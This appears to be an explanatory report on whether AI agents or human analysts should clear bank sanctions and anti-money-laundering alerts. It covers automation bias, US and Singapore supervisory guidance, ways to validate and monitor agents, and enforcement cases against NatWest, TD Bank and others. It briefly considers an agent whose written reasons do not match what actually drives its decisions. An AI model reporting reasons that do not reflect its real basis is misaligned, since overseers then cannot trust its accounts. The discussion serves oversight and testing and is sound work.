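The hardest objection to requiring a human decision is that the person may sign off without really reviewing the case. At ten minutes each, the example bank's 400 alerts a day take 67 hours to review, which is a day's work for eight or nine analysts. If the bank has an AI agent read the files and keeps one analyst to approve its recommendations, that analyst has 72 seconds for each alert in an eight-hour day without breaks.

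With one true match per thousand alerts, the analyst sees a true match about every two and a half days. An analyst who has just approved several hundred correct recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Experiments have found that people supervising machines are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it.

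An analyst's approval could be worse than none if the analyst had no real chance to stop the payment. The bank can still tell its supervisor that a person approved it, and the analyst takes the blame. Managers may also test the agent less thoroughly because they believe someone is checking its work.

Privacy First goes further and argues that banks should not use automated systems to detect crime at all. It says people cannot properly assess what these systems produce and often believe the computer blindly, especially when it confirms their prejudices. Without the systems, banks would again face queues and have to search millions of payments by hand.

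Defenders of human decisions reply that a signature should count only if the reviewer has enough time, authority and information to reach a different answer. The EU's data-protection authorities, in their guidelines on automated decisions, similarly want a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Dutch Banking Association wants overseers to have a mandate, competence and training, along with controls the system cannot override.

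A bank could check much of this in its own records. The case system can show how long each file was open and whether the analyst looked at the passport or only at the agent's summary. The analyst's authority to reject a recommendation is harder to measure, but there are warning signs. For example, if approving takes one click and rejecting takes a two-page form and a talk with a manager, analysts will learn to approve.

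Analysts may depend on the vendor for information about a tool. In *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), the Electronic Money Association, which represents payment firms, asks AMLA how much banks and payment firms must know about the tools they buy, given that vendors keep their algorithms secret. The association thinks it should be enough to understand and challenge a tool's role, outputs, main assumptions and limits, without seeing its source code or training data. That would probably be enough for an analyst too, who needs the importer's records and a list of the agent's known weaknesses far more than its code.

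The reply answers the objection, but human review would still take a lot of staff time. If the agent's preparation cuts a careful review from ten minutes to five, the 400 alerts still take 33 hours a day, or the work of four or five analysts. Five minutes is easy to justify for the Turkish supplier, whose date of birth may be the listed person's with the day and month swapped, but harder to justify for a customer born 40 years after a listed person with the same name.

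## The case for matching human control to the consequences

Many bank supervisors favor a middle course between letting AI clear the checks and having a person review every one. They would base the level of human control on how much harm a system's mistakes could do, whether the bank could undo them, and how much authority the system has to act without human approval.

On this view, two AI tools at the example bank need different amounts of supervision, even if the same language model runs both. The tool that drafts the note explaining an analyst's decision needs little, because the analyst can correct a wrong draft before anything happens. The agent that clears the alert on the Turkish supplier and releases the payment needs a lot, because if it is wrong, a listed person may have the money by the evening.

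Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July 2026 that regulators should be less strict about low-risk uses of AI (Campbell 2026, *Bowman*). Deciding what to require of high-risk uses is harder. US supervisors have had a method for checking risky software since 2011, but in 2026 they declined to extend it to AI agents.

### The 2011 guidance and the 2021 statement

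In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on model risk. They used the term to mean the harm that follows when a bank relies on a wrong model or uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017.

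Its centrepiece was model validation, an independent check that a model is soundly built and performs as intended. Validation had three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators ask whether the design and its assumptions make sense. A sanctions filter that looks only for exact matches assumes that everyone spells a listed person's name the same way, which is false for names transliterated from Arabic.
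- **Ongoing monitoring.** After launch, the bank keeps checking that the right data reach the model and that it still suits the bank's customers.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares the model's output with what actually happened.

Outcomes analysis works well for loans because the bank eventually sees who repays. It works much less well for money laundering because a bank rarely finds out whether a customer it cleared was a criminal.

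The agencies also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who have no stake in the model, know enough to find its flaws and have enough standing to get them fixed. A validator who reports to the model's builder would struggle to be independent, and a junior auditor whom managers ignore would not be able to get flaws fixed.

In April 2021 the agencies explained how the 2011 guidance applied to AML systems. They stressed that it did not have the force of law, left each bank to judge whether its monitoring software counted as a model, and told banks they need not duplicate the testing AML law already required. They also asked for comments on how well the guidance's principles served AML and sanctions compliance.

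Neither document was binding, but they gave examiners and banks a shared idea of what a good test looked like. An examiner who asked for a validation report could expect to find certain things in it.

### What the agencies left out in April 2026

The three agencies replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's bulletin announcing the new version, *Model Risk Management* (2026), rescinds both the 2011 guidance and the 2021 statement. The new guidance keeps validation, monitoring and outcomes analysis. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach.

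The agencies narrowed the definition of a model to a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. They excluded simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory. They also excluded generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it.

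Under these exclusions, a rule that adds up cash deposits and compares the total with $30,000 probably no longer counts as a model, but a statistical model that ranks the resulting alerts still does. An AI agent built on a language model that reads and clears the alerts falls outside the guidance. The agencies therefore have advice for a bank whose software ranks alerts but not for one whose software decides whether to clear them, although a wrong decision usually does more harm than a wrong ranking.

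There is a reasonable defence of this. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that nobody can fully validate a model whose behaviour changes after launch and whose uses depend on its users' ingenuity. On this account, the agencies were being honest about what validation can do. That seems right for a general assistant that every employee can use for anything, but it is less convincing for an agent with one job. The bank can keep the language model version, the instructions and the written policy fixed, test them together, and retest when any of them changes.

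The agencies promised in April to publish a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". It is unclear whether they have. The title of Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) suggests that the OCC had not settled its own position by May. The exclusion was still in place in November, when the OCC told its examiners that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic.

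### How a bank could validate an agent that clears alerts

A bank can test an agent as if it were a model. The validators would start with the written policy and look for listed people whom the agent would clear even if it followed the policy perfectly. Suppose the policy is to clear any alert where the birth dates conflict. This relies on both dates being right, but a sanctions list may have the wrong date for someone, and a sanctioned person may have bought a passport with a false birth date.

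Validators can next test whether the agent follows the policy by changing one fact at a time in an old file. If they replace the supplier's birth date with one 30 years later, the agent should switch from escalating to clearing. If they only reword the supplier's covering letter, the decision should stay the same. If the agent's written reason cites the birth date but changing the date doesn't change its decision, nobody should rely on that reason.

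Then the validators need to estimate how many true matches the agent would clear. They can test it on matches that investigators have confirmed in the past and on invented ones, made by altering the names and details of listed people, as Huyut did. If an agent catches all 100 true matches in a test, its real miss rate could still be about 3%, because an agent that misses 3% has nearly a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. Showing with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 test cases without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The result holds only if the invented cases resemble the real ones.

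Language models can give different answers to the same file. An agent that clears a true match once in every 20 attempts will usually pass a test that tries the file once, so validators should run the difficult files many times.

Finally, someone has to keep testing the agent, because the vendor may update the model, a government may add several hundred names to its sanctions list, or a manager may edit the instructions. If the bank reran a fixed set of test files after every such change, it would catch many of the resulting faults before a payment goes out. The people who run these tests should not work for the vendor or for the manager whose costs the agent cuts, and they need the power to suspend the agent.

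### Looking just below the line

Validators also have to look for cases that never became alerts. The usual method is below-the-line testing, in which investigators examine cases just under an alert threshold to see whether any involve suspicious activity.

For example, one rule raises an alert when cash deposits of around $3,000 reach $30,000 within 15 days. A launderer who deposits $27,000 avoids the alert. To see how often this happens, the bank reruns the rule on last year's deposits with the threshold lowered to $24,000. Suppose this produces 2,000 extra cases, and investigators read a random 200, mixed with ordinary alerts so that they don't know which are which. They find six that deserve a suspicious activity report.

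Six in 200 is 3%, so the bank's best estimate is that the threshold hid about 60 reportable cases. Because the sample is small, the true number could be roughly 25 to 130. If the investigators had found none, there could still have been about 30.

The bank then has to decide whether to move the $30,000 threshold. Reading all 2,000 extra cases at ten minutes each would take 333 hours, or about five and a half hours for each report filed. It would help to know what share of cases just above the threshold lead to a report. If that is also about 3%, the threshold doesn't separate suspicious customers from ordinary ones, and the bank may have chosen it mainly because it produced a number of alerts its staff could handle, a practice that has had bad consequences for some banks.

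Random sampling is nearly useless for sanctions because listed people are so rare. If a name filter scores similarity out of 100 and raises an alert at 85, investigators could read thousands of names that scored between 75 and 84 without finding one listed person. Feeding the filter altered names from the list and checking their scores works better. Huyut's test with Turkish spellings took this approach.

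An AI agent that clears alerts draws a second line, between the cases it clears and those it escalates, and a bank can test this line too. In the earlier example, an agent cleared 99,000 alerts, including ten true matches, and a random check of 1,000 had about a 10% chance of finding at least one. Suppose the bank instead runs the agent on every file several times and picks out the 5,000 cleared alerts on which its answers varied most. If eight of the ten missed matches are among them, a random check of 1,000 of those 5,000 has an 83% chance of finding at least one.

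The other two misses are more worrying. They are far from borderline, and the agent clears them confidently every time, perhaps because it misreads a type of document. A bank needs planted cases to find these misses, and some purely random checks to find the kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

### The OCC's framework of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the OCC announced a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in ordinary business (*Super Intelligence*, 2026). Its examiners can use the framework on the systems the OCC had left out in April. Following an executive order, the OCC now calls AI "super intelligence". The term usually means a system far more capable than any person, but here it covers everything that US law already called AI, including ordinary chatbots, along with the technology's future promise.

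The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved the text. This is human-in-the-loop control, one of the two forms of oversight the framework describes.

The OCC's overarching principle is that a bank's controls "could" become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. It suggests classifying a system by those consequences, how much agency the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, but not by its technical sophistication. It points out that a simple program able to start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

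The framework has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. For each pillar, the table gives a question an examiner might ask about the example bank's agent.

| Pillar | A question about an agent that clears sanctions alerts |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Which alerts may it clear, and may it also release the payment? |
| Risk | What happens if it clears a true match? |
| Control | What stops it from clearing an alert when a record fails to load? |
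| Oversight | Who watches its decisions, and who answers for them? |
| Resilience | If the bank switches it off, who reviews the alerts? |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work? |

A bank might overlook whether it could still review its alerts with the agent switched off. The example bank needs eight or nine analysts to review its 400 daily alerts by hand. If it has kept only two, they can close 96 a day, and the queue grows by about 300 a day while the agent is off. After two working weeks, about 3,000 payments and customers are waiting. A manager who knows this will be slow to switch the agent off, even with good reason to distrust it.

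The framework also covers human-on-the-loop control. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), this means active monitoring by someone with the authority and "practical ability to intervene".

A bank can fail to meet that definition even if it gives the supervisor full authority over payments. If payments leave the moment the agent clears them, a supervisor who notices a problem at four o'clock can stop only the later ones. Holding each payment for an hour after clearance would slow payments down, but it would give the supervisor time to intervene. At 400 alerts in an eight-hour day, about 50 payments would be on hold at any moment, and the supervisor could stop them all.

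### Where a sanctions agent belongs

The OCC offers an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. An agent that clears sanctions alerts and releases the payments without a person approving each decision belongs in or near the highest tier.

The factors Morrison Foerster lists from the framework include the consequence of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and the system's autonomy and permissions. The agent is risky by all of these measures. Paying a blocked person breaks the law even if the bank meant no harm. Once the money reaches a foreign bank, the sender can ask for it back but usually cannot force its return. The agent acts alone and needs access to both customers' passports and the payment system. It also depends on other systems, such as the feed that supplies the latest sanctions list, and a fault there affects every alert that follows.

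The risk of clearing a true match weighs against a lower tier, even though 999 of every 1,000 alerts are false and the average decision therefore carries little risk. The framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and clearing a true match is a good example of such an event.

The same software moves down the scale if the bank gives it less to do. This is one way to sort its possible jobs:

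| What the software may do | Likely harm from a mistake | Can the bank undo it? | Human control that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a note for an analyst | A misleading explanation | Yes, before the decision | The analyst reads the evidence as well as the draft |
| Escalate an alert | A delay to an innocent payment | Mostly | An investigator decides, and the bank tracks delays |
| Clear an alert on a customer with no payment waiting | A listed person keeps an account | Partly, by reopening the alert | Sampling, with a fresh check before large payments |
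| Clear an alert and release the payment | A listed person receives money | Usually not | Approval first, except for a narrow class of well-tested cases |

Most of the time banks would save comes from the exception in the last row. Suppose that in 300 of the 400 daily alerts, the customer was born at least 20 years before or after every date on the list entry and has a different nationality. The bank tests this class thoroughly, then lets software clear it. Analysts decide the remaining 100 alerts, which takes two or three of them a total of about 17 hours a day. They still review the Turkish supplier carefully, while the software clears the customer born 40 years after his namesake.

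A bank hardly needs AI for those 300, though. A few lines of ordinary code can compare years of birth, and anyone can work out in advance what that code will do. AI would be more useful for the messier alerts, where someone has to read letters and compare spellings, but this approach leaves those to people. AI agents may therefore contribute less to the middle view's savings than their vendors hope, at least until testing shows which of the messier alerts an agent can safely clear.

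The OCC's criteria also have a flaw. If human oversight lowers a system's risk classification, a bank can move its agent down a tier by adding an analyst who signs off an alert every 72 seconds, even though that analyst may catch very little. It would be safer to classify the agent as if it had no human oversight, and then assess whether the proposed oversight is good enough for that tier.

Classifying by consequences also leaves open whose consequences count. The factors include the impact on customers and the financial impact. Both are small when a bank wrongly clears a launderer who is never caught, because the harm falls on the victims of the original crime. A bank that looks only at its own losses could in good faith put its AML agent in too low a tier.

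### State examiners and Singapore

State regulators moved before the OCC did. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook for examining AI. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), it contains questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. Unlike the federal guidance, it covers generative AI, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026).

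State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, Pape reports. But most of the largest banks have national charters, so the OCC's framework matters more for the institutions that handle the greatest volume of payments. State banks also have a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and may be told different things by their state and federal supervisors.

A state can also go beyond a playbook and set binding rules. Since 2017, New York's Part 504 has required the banks it supervises to test their transaction monitoring and sanctions filters before and after launch. Each year, the board or a senior officer must certify compliance. The rule predates AI agents, but it applies whatever technology a bank uses.

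Singapore's approach resembles the OCC's but gives banks more reason to follow it. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines under which financial institutions would list their uses of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, and assess each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Institutions would apply stronger controls, including human oversight, to the uses that matter most. Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS may consider how well a bank has followed them when it assesses the bank's risk.

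An agent that clears sanctions alerts would rank high on impact and reliance. Complexity is a further criterion, though the OCC tells examiners to look past technical sophistication. Both approaches have merit, because complexity doesn't change the harm from a payment to a listed person, but it does affect how easily the bank can predict and find mistakes. A rule that compares years of birth and an agent that reads the whole file may have the same power to release a payment, yet the agent needs much more testing. The OCC partly recognises this by listing explainability among its factors.

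The European Union is less flexible, since Article 76(5) of its anti-money-laundering regulation names certain decisions that need human involvement however low the stakes.

### Does optional guidance leave a gap?

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use its framework to assess their own AI, and that the framework sets no enforceable standards. The April guidance is also unenforceable and does not cover AI agents. A US bank could therefore let an agent clear sanctions alerts without departing from any federal guidance on testing agents.

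American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could name the person, not the committee, accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without having to phone someone first. In September a group of state attorneys general warned Congress about AI in the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, notes that federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while the attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. Meanwhile, Quartz (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, planned to deploy agents in 2026 that can work for hours without human intervention.

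The usual reply, made in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026), is that banks already have duties and examiners already have tools. A bank must still refuse to pay blocked persons and report suspicious activity, whoever or whatever reviews its alerts. AML law requires independent testing of the bank's program, and federal law requires regulators to review AML procedures at every examination. An examiner who finds that an agent has been clearing suspicious cases can act under these existing rules without any guidance on AI. Banks can also learn from the framework roughly what examiners will ask, so a sensible bank will prepare answers even though it doesn't have to.

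Detailed rules would have drawbacks too. If the agencies had written them in 2023, the rules would probably have described chatbots, and banks might now be documenting the wrong risks. Bowman seems to hold both views. In a May speech quoted by Quartz, she said that banks were relying on existing frameworks for AI, but supervisors "should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future".

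The reply is strongest on liability and weaker on finding mistakes early, because the existing duties don't tell a bank how many test cases an agent must pass before it starts work, or how often to check what it has cleared. Examiners can ask to see such tests, but their power to insist on them may have shrunk in August 2026, when the OCC and the FDIC finalised new supervision standards. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that the standards direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit supervisory "lookbacks". Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes a move away from concerns about process and documentation. FinCEN's proposed AML rule points in a similar direction.

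That shift fits badly with automated alert review. Bad loans show up as losses in a bank's accounts, but nothing comparable shows up when an agent clears true matches. The first visible sign of trouble is likely to be a problem of process or documentation, such as a missing test or a thin record. If the limits on lookbacks also make it harder to order a fresh review of old alerts, examiners will lose one of the best ways to find out what an agent has missed.

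The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap the new limits on bank examiners because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Regulators could instead keep the limits but make an exception for systems that act without approval. Without prescribing a method, they could require any bank whose software clears sanctions or AML alerts by itself to estimate how many true cases the software clears, have someone independent check the estimate, and show the result to any examiner who asks.

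## How well human reviewers caught financial crime

Critics of automation expect people to notice what software misses, while supporters expect overworked analysts to miss a lot. Regulators' enforcement cases contain evidence for both views. At some banks, analysts cleared alerts they had barely examined. At others, staff recognised money laundering and reported it, but the people who received their reports didn't act.

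### Too little time and too few analysts

At CommunityBank of Texas, analysts handled about 100 alerts a day and cleared cases without investigating them properly. An analyst who works through 100 alerts in eight hours has less than five minutes for each. That may be enough time to check a name and date of birth against a sanctions list, but rarely enough to find out why a customer keeps depositing cash. FinCEN fined the bank $8 million in December 2021. The OCC (2021), which imposed a separate $1 million penalty, found that the bank had failed to file complete and timely reports on about $100 million of suspicious activity.

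A person had made the decision on each of those alerts, so a rule requiring a human decision in every check would have changed nothing at CommunityBank unless it also gave the analysts enough time.

In September 2023 FinCEN fined Shinhan Bank America, the US arm of a South Korean bank, $15 million, and New York's financial regulator fined it another $10 million. According to FinCEN, the bank had heard about its deficiencies as early as 2015. *Fintech Focus*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that regulators blamed chronic understaffing for a large backlog of alerts and for late suspicious activity reports (SARs).

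Money Laundering Watch's *FinCEN issues a 15 million dollar civil penalty against Shinhan Bank America* (2023) reports that the bank hired too few analysts, that many of them left, and that those who remained lacked the training and experience to reach well-supported decisions. The bank filed several hundred suspicious activity reports (SARs) an average of about 119 days late. Since the law allows 30 days to file, the authorities learned of the activity, on average, about five months after the bank had grounds for suspicion.

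Shinhan's analysts sometimes cleared an alert because the bank had already filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) or a routine cash report on the customer. But a report on deposits in March doesn't explain deposits in June, and an earlier SAR is a reason to examine new alerts more closely. A bank that trained an AI agent on decisions like these could teach it the same shortcut.

In late 2016, prosecutors charged one of Shinhan's customers, a New York cosmetic surgeon, with manslaughter after a patient died. Over roughly the next year, the surgeon moved about $2.7 million between accounts in what looked like an attempt to hide assets. The bank reported the transfers at least a year after they stopped. Money Laundering Watch doubts that a bank can always spot such activity, since it would need to know a lot about the customer's life. An AI agent that searched the news for every customer with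 an alert might have found the indictment within seconds.

Both cases support the argument for automation, because lack of time caused many of the mistakes. But a bank that won't pay for enough analysts may not pay to test an AI agent properly either.

### NatWest and the gold dealer

Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer in Bradford, opened an account with the British bank NatWest in November 2011. The dealer expected sales of £15 million a year, and the bank's file recorded that NatWest would handle no cash for the firm. Over the next five years the firm deposited about £365 million, including £264 million in cash. On 13 December 2021 a court fined NatWest £264.8 million, after it became the first bank to be criminally convicted under the UK's 2007 money-laundering regulations.

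In *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc*, the sentencing judge, Cockerill (2021), reviewed each warning. Between November 2013 and June 2016, staff filed 11 internal reports about the firm and the monitoring software raised 10 alerts.

The staff reports contained details that the software could not have recorded. At a cash centre in Washington, a town in north-east England, employees noticed that many of the banknotes were Scottish, which was odd for a firm so far from the border. Some smelled musty, as if they had been in storage for a long time. The employees set up a team to track the deposits and repeatedly phoned and emailed other departments. In Basingstoke, an experienced cash-centre manager told a financial crime manager that this was the most suspicious activity he had ever seen, but the financial crime manager decided the explanations on file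 were good enough.

The software had less accurate information about the same money because it wrongly treated cash paid in through the bank's cash centres as cheques. Its rules for cash therefore never examined those deposits. Its most frequent alerts on the firm came from a general rule that compared recent activity with past activity, and the next most frequent came from a rule for large cheques.

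Other employees saw the cash but filed no reports. Some branches and cash centres took between £12 million and £43 million without reporting it. Customers brought in so much cash that it tore the bin bags they carried it in and didn't all fit in the safes. The Independent reports that the Southall branch took £42 million in 14 months without reporting it as suspicious.

### Why NatWest's investigators closed the alerts

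The firm began depositing large amounts of cash in November 2013. Over about the next two years, NatWest completed 19 investigations into reports and alerts about the firm. The investigators never recorded an assessment of whether the firm's explanation for the change was credible.

The reviewers lacked much of the information they needed. They didn't have the form describing the firm's expected business and didn't ask for it. They also couldn't open the database where the relationship manager, the employee responsible for the account, kept notes. They asked for access in April 2015, but there is no record that anyone granted it. Instead, they relied heavily on the relationship manager, who saw the customer often and vouched for the firm.

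Most of the investigators worked in a new office with inexperienced staff and high turnover. Managers there emphasised closing alerts within 30 days, and many investigators put speed ahead of thoroughness. They also judged each alert on its own, without considering what several earlier ones might mean together. The software learned from their decisions, so each alert they cleared made it less likely to raise another.

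These failures weaken the argument that many reviewers give a bank many separate chances to catch a criminal. If each of the 19 investigations had independently had only a one-in-five chance of exposing the firm, the chance of all 19 failing would have been about 1.4%. But the investigations probably weren't independent. The investigators trusted the same source, lacked the same files and were under the same pressure to finish quickly, so they tended to make the same mistake.

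NatWest filed no SAR on Fowler Oldfield itself until the police told the bank in June 2016 about their own investigation. It then filed 13, covering conduct back to 2013. Greed only partly explains this. The bank as a whole made a small loss on the relationship, although The Independent reports that by 2014 the firm was its most lucrative client in Bradford.

### TD Bank tells its branches to stop reporting

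TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, agreed on 10 October 2024 to pay $3.1 billion to four federal authorities, according to ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024). MLex's *TD Bank fined record $1.3 billion by US FinCEN* (2024) describes FinCEN's $1.3 billion share as the agency's largest penalty ever against a bank or other deposit-taker.

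Da Ying Sze, a New York man, ran the best-documented scheme. The Department of Justice found that he moved more than $470 million through TD Bank, sometimes bringing in over $1 million in cash in a day. He paid the money into accounts in other people's names, then had the bank wire it elsewhere or turn it into official bank checks.

Many TD Bank employees recognized signs of money laundering. Rev's *Merrick Garland Announces Legal Actions Against TD Bank*, a transcript of the attorney general's remarks, quotes their messages. In late 2020 a branch manager asked regional managers to act because tellers no longer felt comfortable handling the transactions. In February 2021 another employee saw that Sze's network had bought more than $1 million of bank checks with cash in one day, and asked, "How is that not money laundering?" A back-office colleague replied, "Oh, it 100% is."

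Branch staff also used the formal channel. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes an internal report from May 2020 that identified two members of the network working together at several branches and cash machines. TD's investigators filed a SAR, but it didn't clearly explain that the two were cooperating or list both as suspects. FinCEN thinks a better SAR would have helped the police find the network sooner.

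The branches kept reporting. A manager in the investigations unit then told the branches they needn't send more reports about these people for six months, because the unit was already investigating them. Some employees took such instructions to mean that the bank's AML managers had approved the activity. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* lists orders to stop filing internal reports among the bank's main failures.

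The instruction had some logic, since a busy investigator doesn't need to open ten cases on the same two people. But the later reports could have shown how much money was moving and who else was involved. TD could have kept them with very little work by attaching each new report to the existing case.

TD's software helped less than its tellers did, because in 2011 the bank had "temporarily" paused the rule that flagged large cash deposits in business accounts and then left it off for at least a decade. As a result, the only alarms raised within the bank about Sze's deposits often came from staff.

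### Overload and bribery at TD

By 2018 TD's AML department had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts, and it finished fewer than 60% of alerts within its own time limits. When a senior executive expressed concern in 2019, the global head of AML responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

Senior managers overlooked warnings too. A clothing company linked to Sze put through $8 million to $20 million in cash each quarter of 2020, including months when the pandemic had hurt many businesses that rely on cash. An AML analyst singled the company out in a report on the bank's largest cash customers. The officer in charge of US AML compliance responded only by asking for the report quarterly instead of monthly.

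Even a correct decision by an investigator didn't always protect the bank. In October 2018 investigators asked TD to close the accounts of a brokerage firm with more than $200 million in suspicious foreign activity, but the bank didn't do so until July 2019. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were waiting to be closed received more than $5 billion. For part of that time, one employee reviewed all the requests to close retail accounts. If an AI agent had doubled the number of criminals investigators identified, it might only have lengthened the queue of accounts waiting to be closed.

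Some TD Bank employees helped the criminals. Sze gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. According to the Department of Justice, the bank filed over 500 reports on his cash transactions, covering more than $400 million, without identifying him as the person making them. Attorney General Merrick Garland said that five employees took part in a separate laundering scheme. Adding people to a check gives criminals more people to bribe, even though it also adds people who might object to a crime.

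TD also caught a few cases of suspicious activity. In May 2021 an employee's report led an analyst to accounts that showed signs of human trafficking, many of which used instant-payment services such as Zelle. The analyst found that no automated alert had flagged the activity and sent a manager examples of what the software was missing. In April 2024, by contrast, a newly installed rule that looks for changes in customers' behaviour led TD to report activity that its staff had missed for four years.

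### The whistleblower at Danske Bank

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest, had a branch in Estonia that served thousands of customers from Russia and other countries. About €200 billion passed through their accounts between 2007 and 2015. The branch ran its own computer system, so the monitoring Danske used in Copenhagen didn't cover it.

In December 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran the trading unit at Danske Bank's Estonian branch, emailed executives in Copenhagen. He had discovered that one customer, a British partnership, had filed false accounts with the UK's company register, and he accused the bank of "knowingly dealing with criminals". Danske's internal auditors visited the branch early in 2014 and found support for his main concerns.

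The bank still didn't investigate properly, according to the law firm Bruun & Hjejle, which examined the affair for Danske in 2018. Danske took until about the start of 2016 to shut down the business with foreign customers. In December 2022 it pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to pay about $2 billion.

An AI agent could easily have done part of what Wilkinson did. It could have compared every British customer's account balance with its public filings, without needing a prior reason for suspicion. But Wilkinson also took his concerns above local managers when they were part of the problem. A bank would have to build that step into the system, for example by having the agent send certain findings straight to auditors at head office. Even so, the auditors in this case agreed with the warning, and the bank was still slow to act on it.

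### The people who noticed mostly weren't reviewing alerts

NatWest's cash handlers, TD's tellers and Danske's trader weren't employed to review alerts, so they would still have been there to smell the banknotes or look up the company accounts if their banks had used AI agents to clear alerts. Their example is a good reason to keep staff who deal with customers and to protect them when they report concerns, but a weaker reason to have an analyst decide every alert.

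Some changes outside compliance may matter as much as AI to whether staff notice financial crime. A NatWest service let business customers, and other people paying in on their behalf, deposit cash at a branch without dealing with its staff. The judge called it particularly vulnerable to money laundering. When a bank replaces a counter with a machine, it loses an employee who might have noticed a suspicious deposit, such as cash brought in bin bags.

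However, the employees' reports went to case reviewers, whom an agent might replace. An agent with access to NatWest's full records could have read all 11 staff reports together and compared the promise of no cash with £264 million in deposits, and it probably would have found the contradiction. But if it had only the investigators' restricted files and instructions to accept the relationship manager's word, it would probably have closed the same cases they did, and faster.

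NatWest's changes after the scandal would be useful whether people or AI review the alerts. The bank began to require a further review when its investigators repeatedly decided not to report the same account. It also trained them to challenge relationship managers and to make fresh decisions instead of following earlier ones.

### Alerts, reports and hours of work

Statistics on ordinary review mostly measure how much work banks do. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018. In 2017, they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. This is only a rough measure of how often alerts lead to SARs, because some SARs start with a report from staff instead. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

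The figure doesn't show whether the other 96% were useful. Investigators can search SARs without contacting the bank, and a report may become useful years later when another bank names the same person.

A more recent survey by the same group found that banks spend 21.41 hours on each SAR, according to *Joint Trades to FinCEN*, a summary from SIFMA, the US securities industry's association. FinCEN had estimated 1.98 hours. Banks want FinCEN to require fewer reports, so they have a reason to overestimate the hours, but a tenfold gap is hard to explain by that alone. JD Supra's *FinCEN Round Up* reports more than four million SARs a year as of 2022. It also reports that 19,395 SARs cited a FinCEN alert on the exploitation of older people, while 923 cited one on Russian sanctions evasion. These counts don't measure how often the banks' suspicions were right.

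The share of alerts that lead to a SAR can rise while detection gets worse. Suppose a bank reviews 1,000 alerts and files 40 SARs, a yield of 4%. It then raises its thresholds and gets 400 alerts and 28 SARs, a yield of 7%. The analysts look more productive, but the bank has stopped reporting 12 suspicious customers. FinCEN found that in the earlier years, TD focused mainly on this yield and on reducing false positives when it adjusted its monitoring rules, and paid much less attention to the suspicious activity it was missing.

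A low yield may also mean either that most alerts are false or that analysts are clearing true ones. CommunityBank's reviewers could have lowered the bank's yield just by working too fast.

### Whether two analysts would agree

If two trained analysts read the same file and reach different decisions, at least one of them is wrong or the bank's policy is unclear. Banks seldom publish how often this happens. NatWest provides some indirect evidence, because employees at many of its sites dealt with the same customer at about the same time. One centre set up a team to watch the deposits, while others took tens of millions of pounds and reported nothing. The employees didn't all see the same facts, and few would have seen so many of the Scottish notes, but many saw extraordinary amounts of cash and came to opposite conclusions.

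A bank could measure agreement directly by having two analysts review the same alerts without seeing each other's answers. But a high agreement rate could be due to chance. If each analyst cleared 95% of alerts and escalated 5% at random, they would still agree about 90.5% of the time, because both would clear most alerts.

Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

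$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

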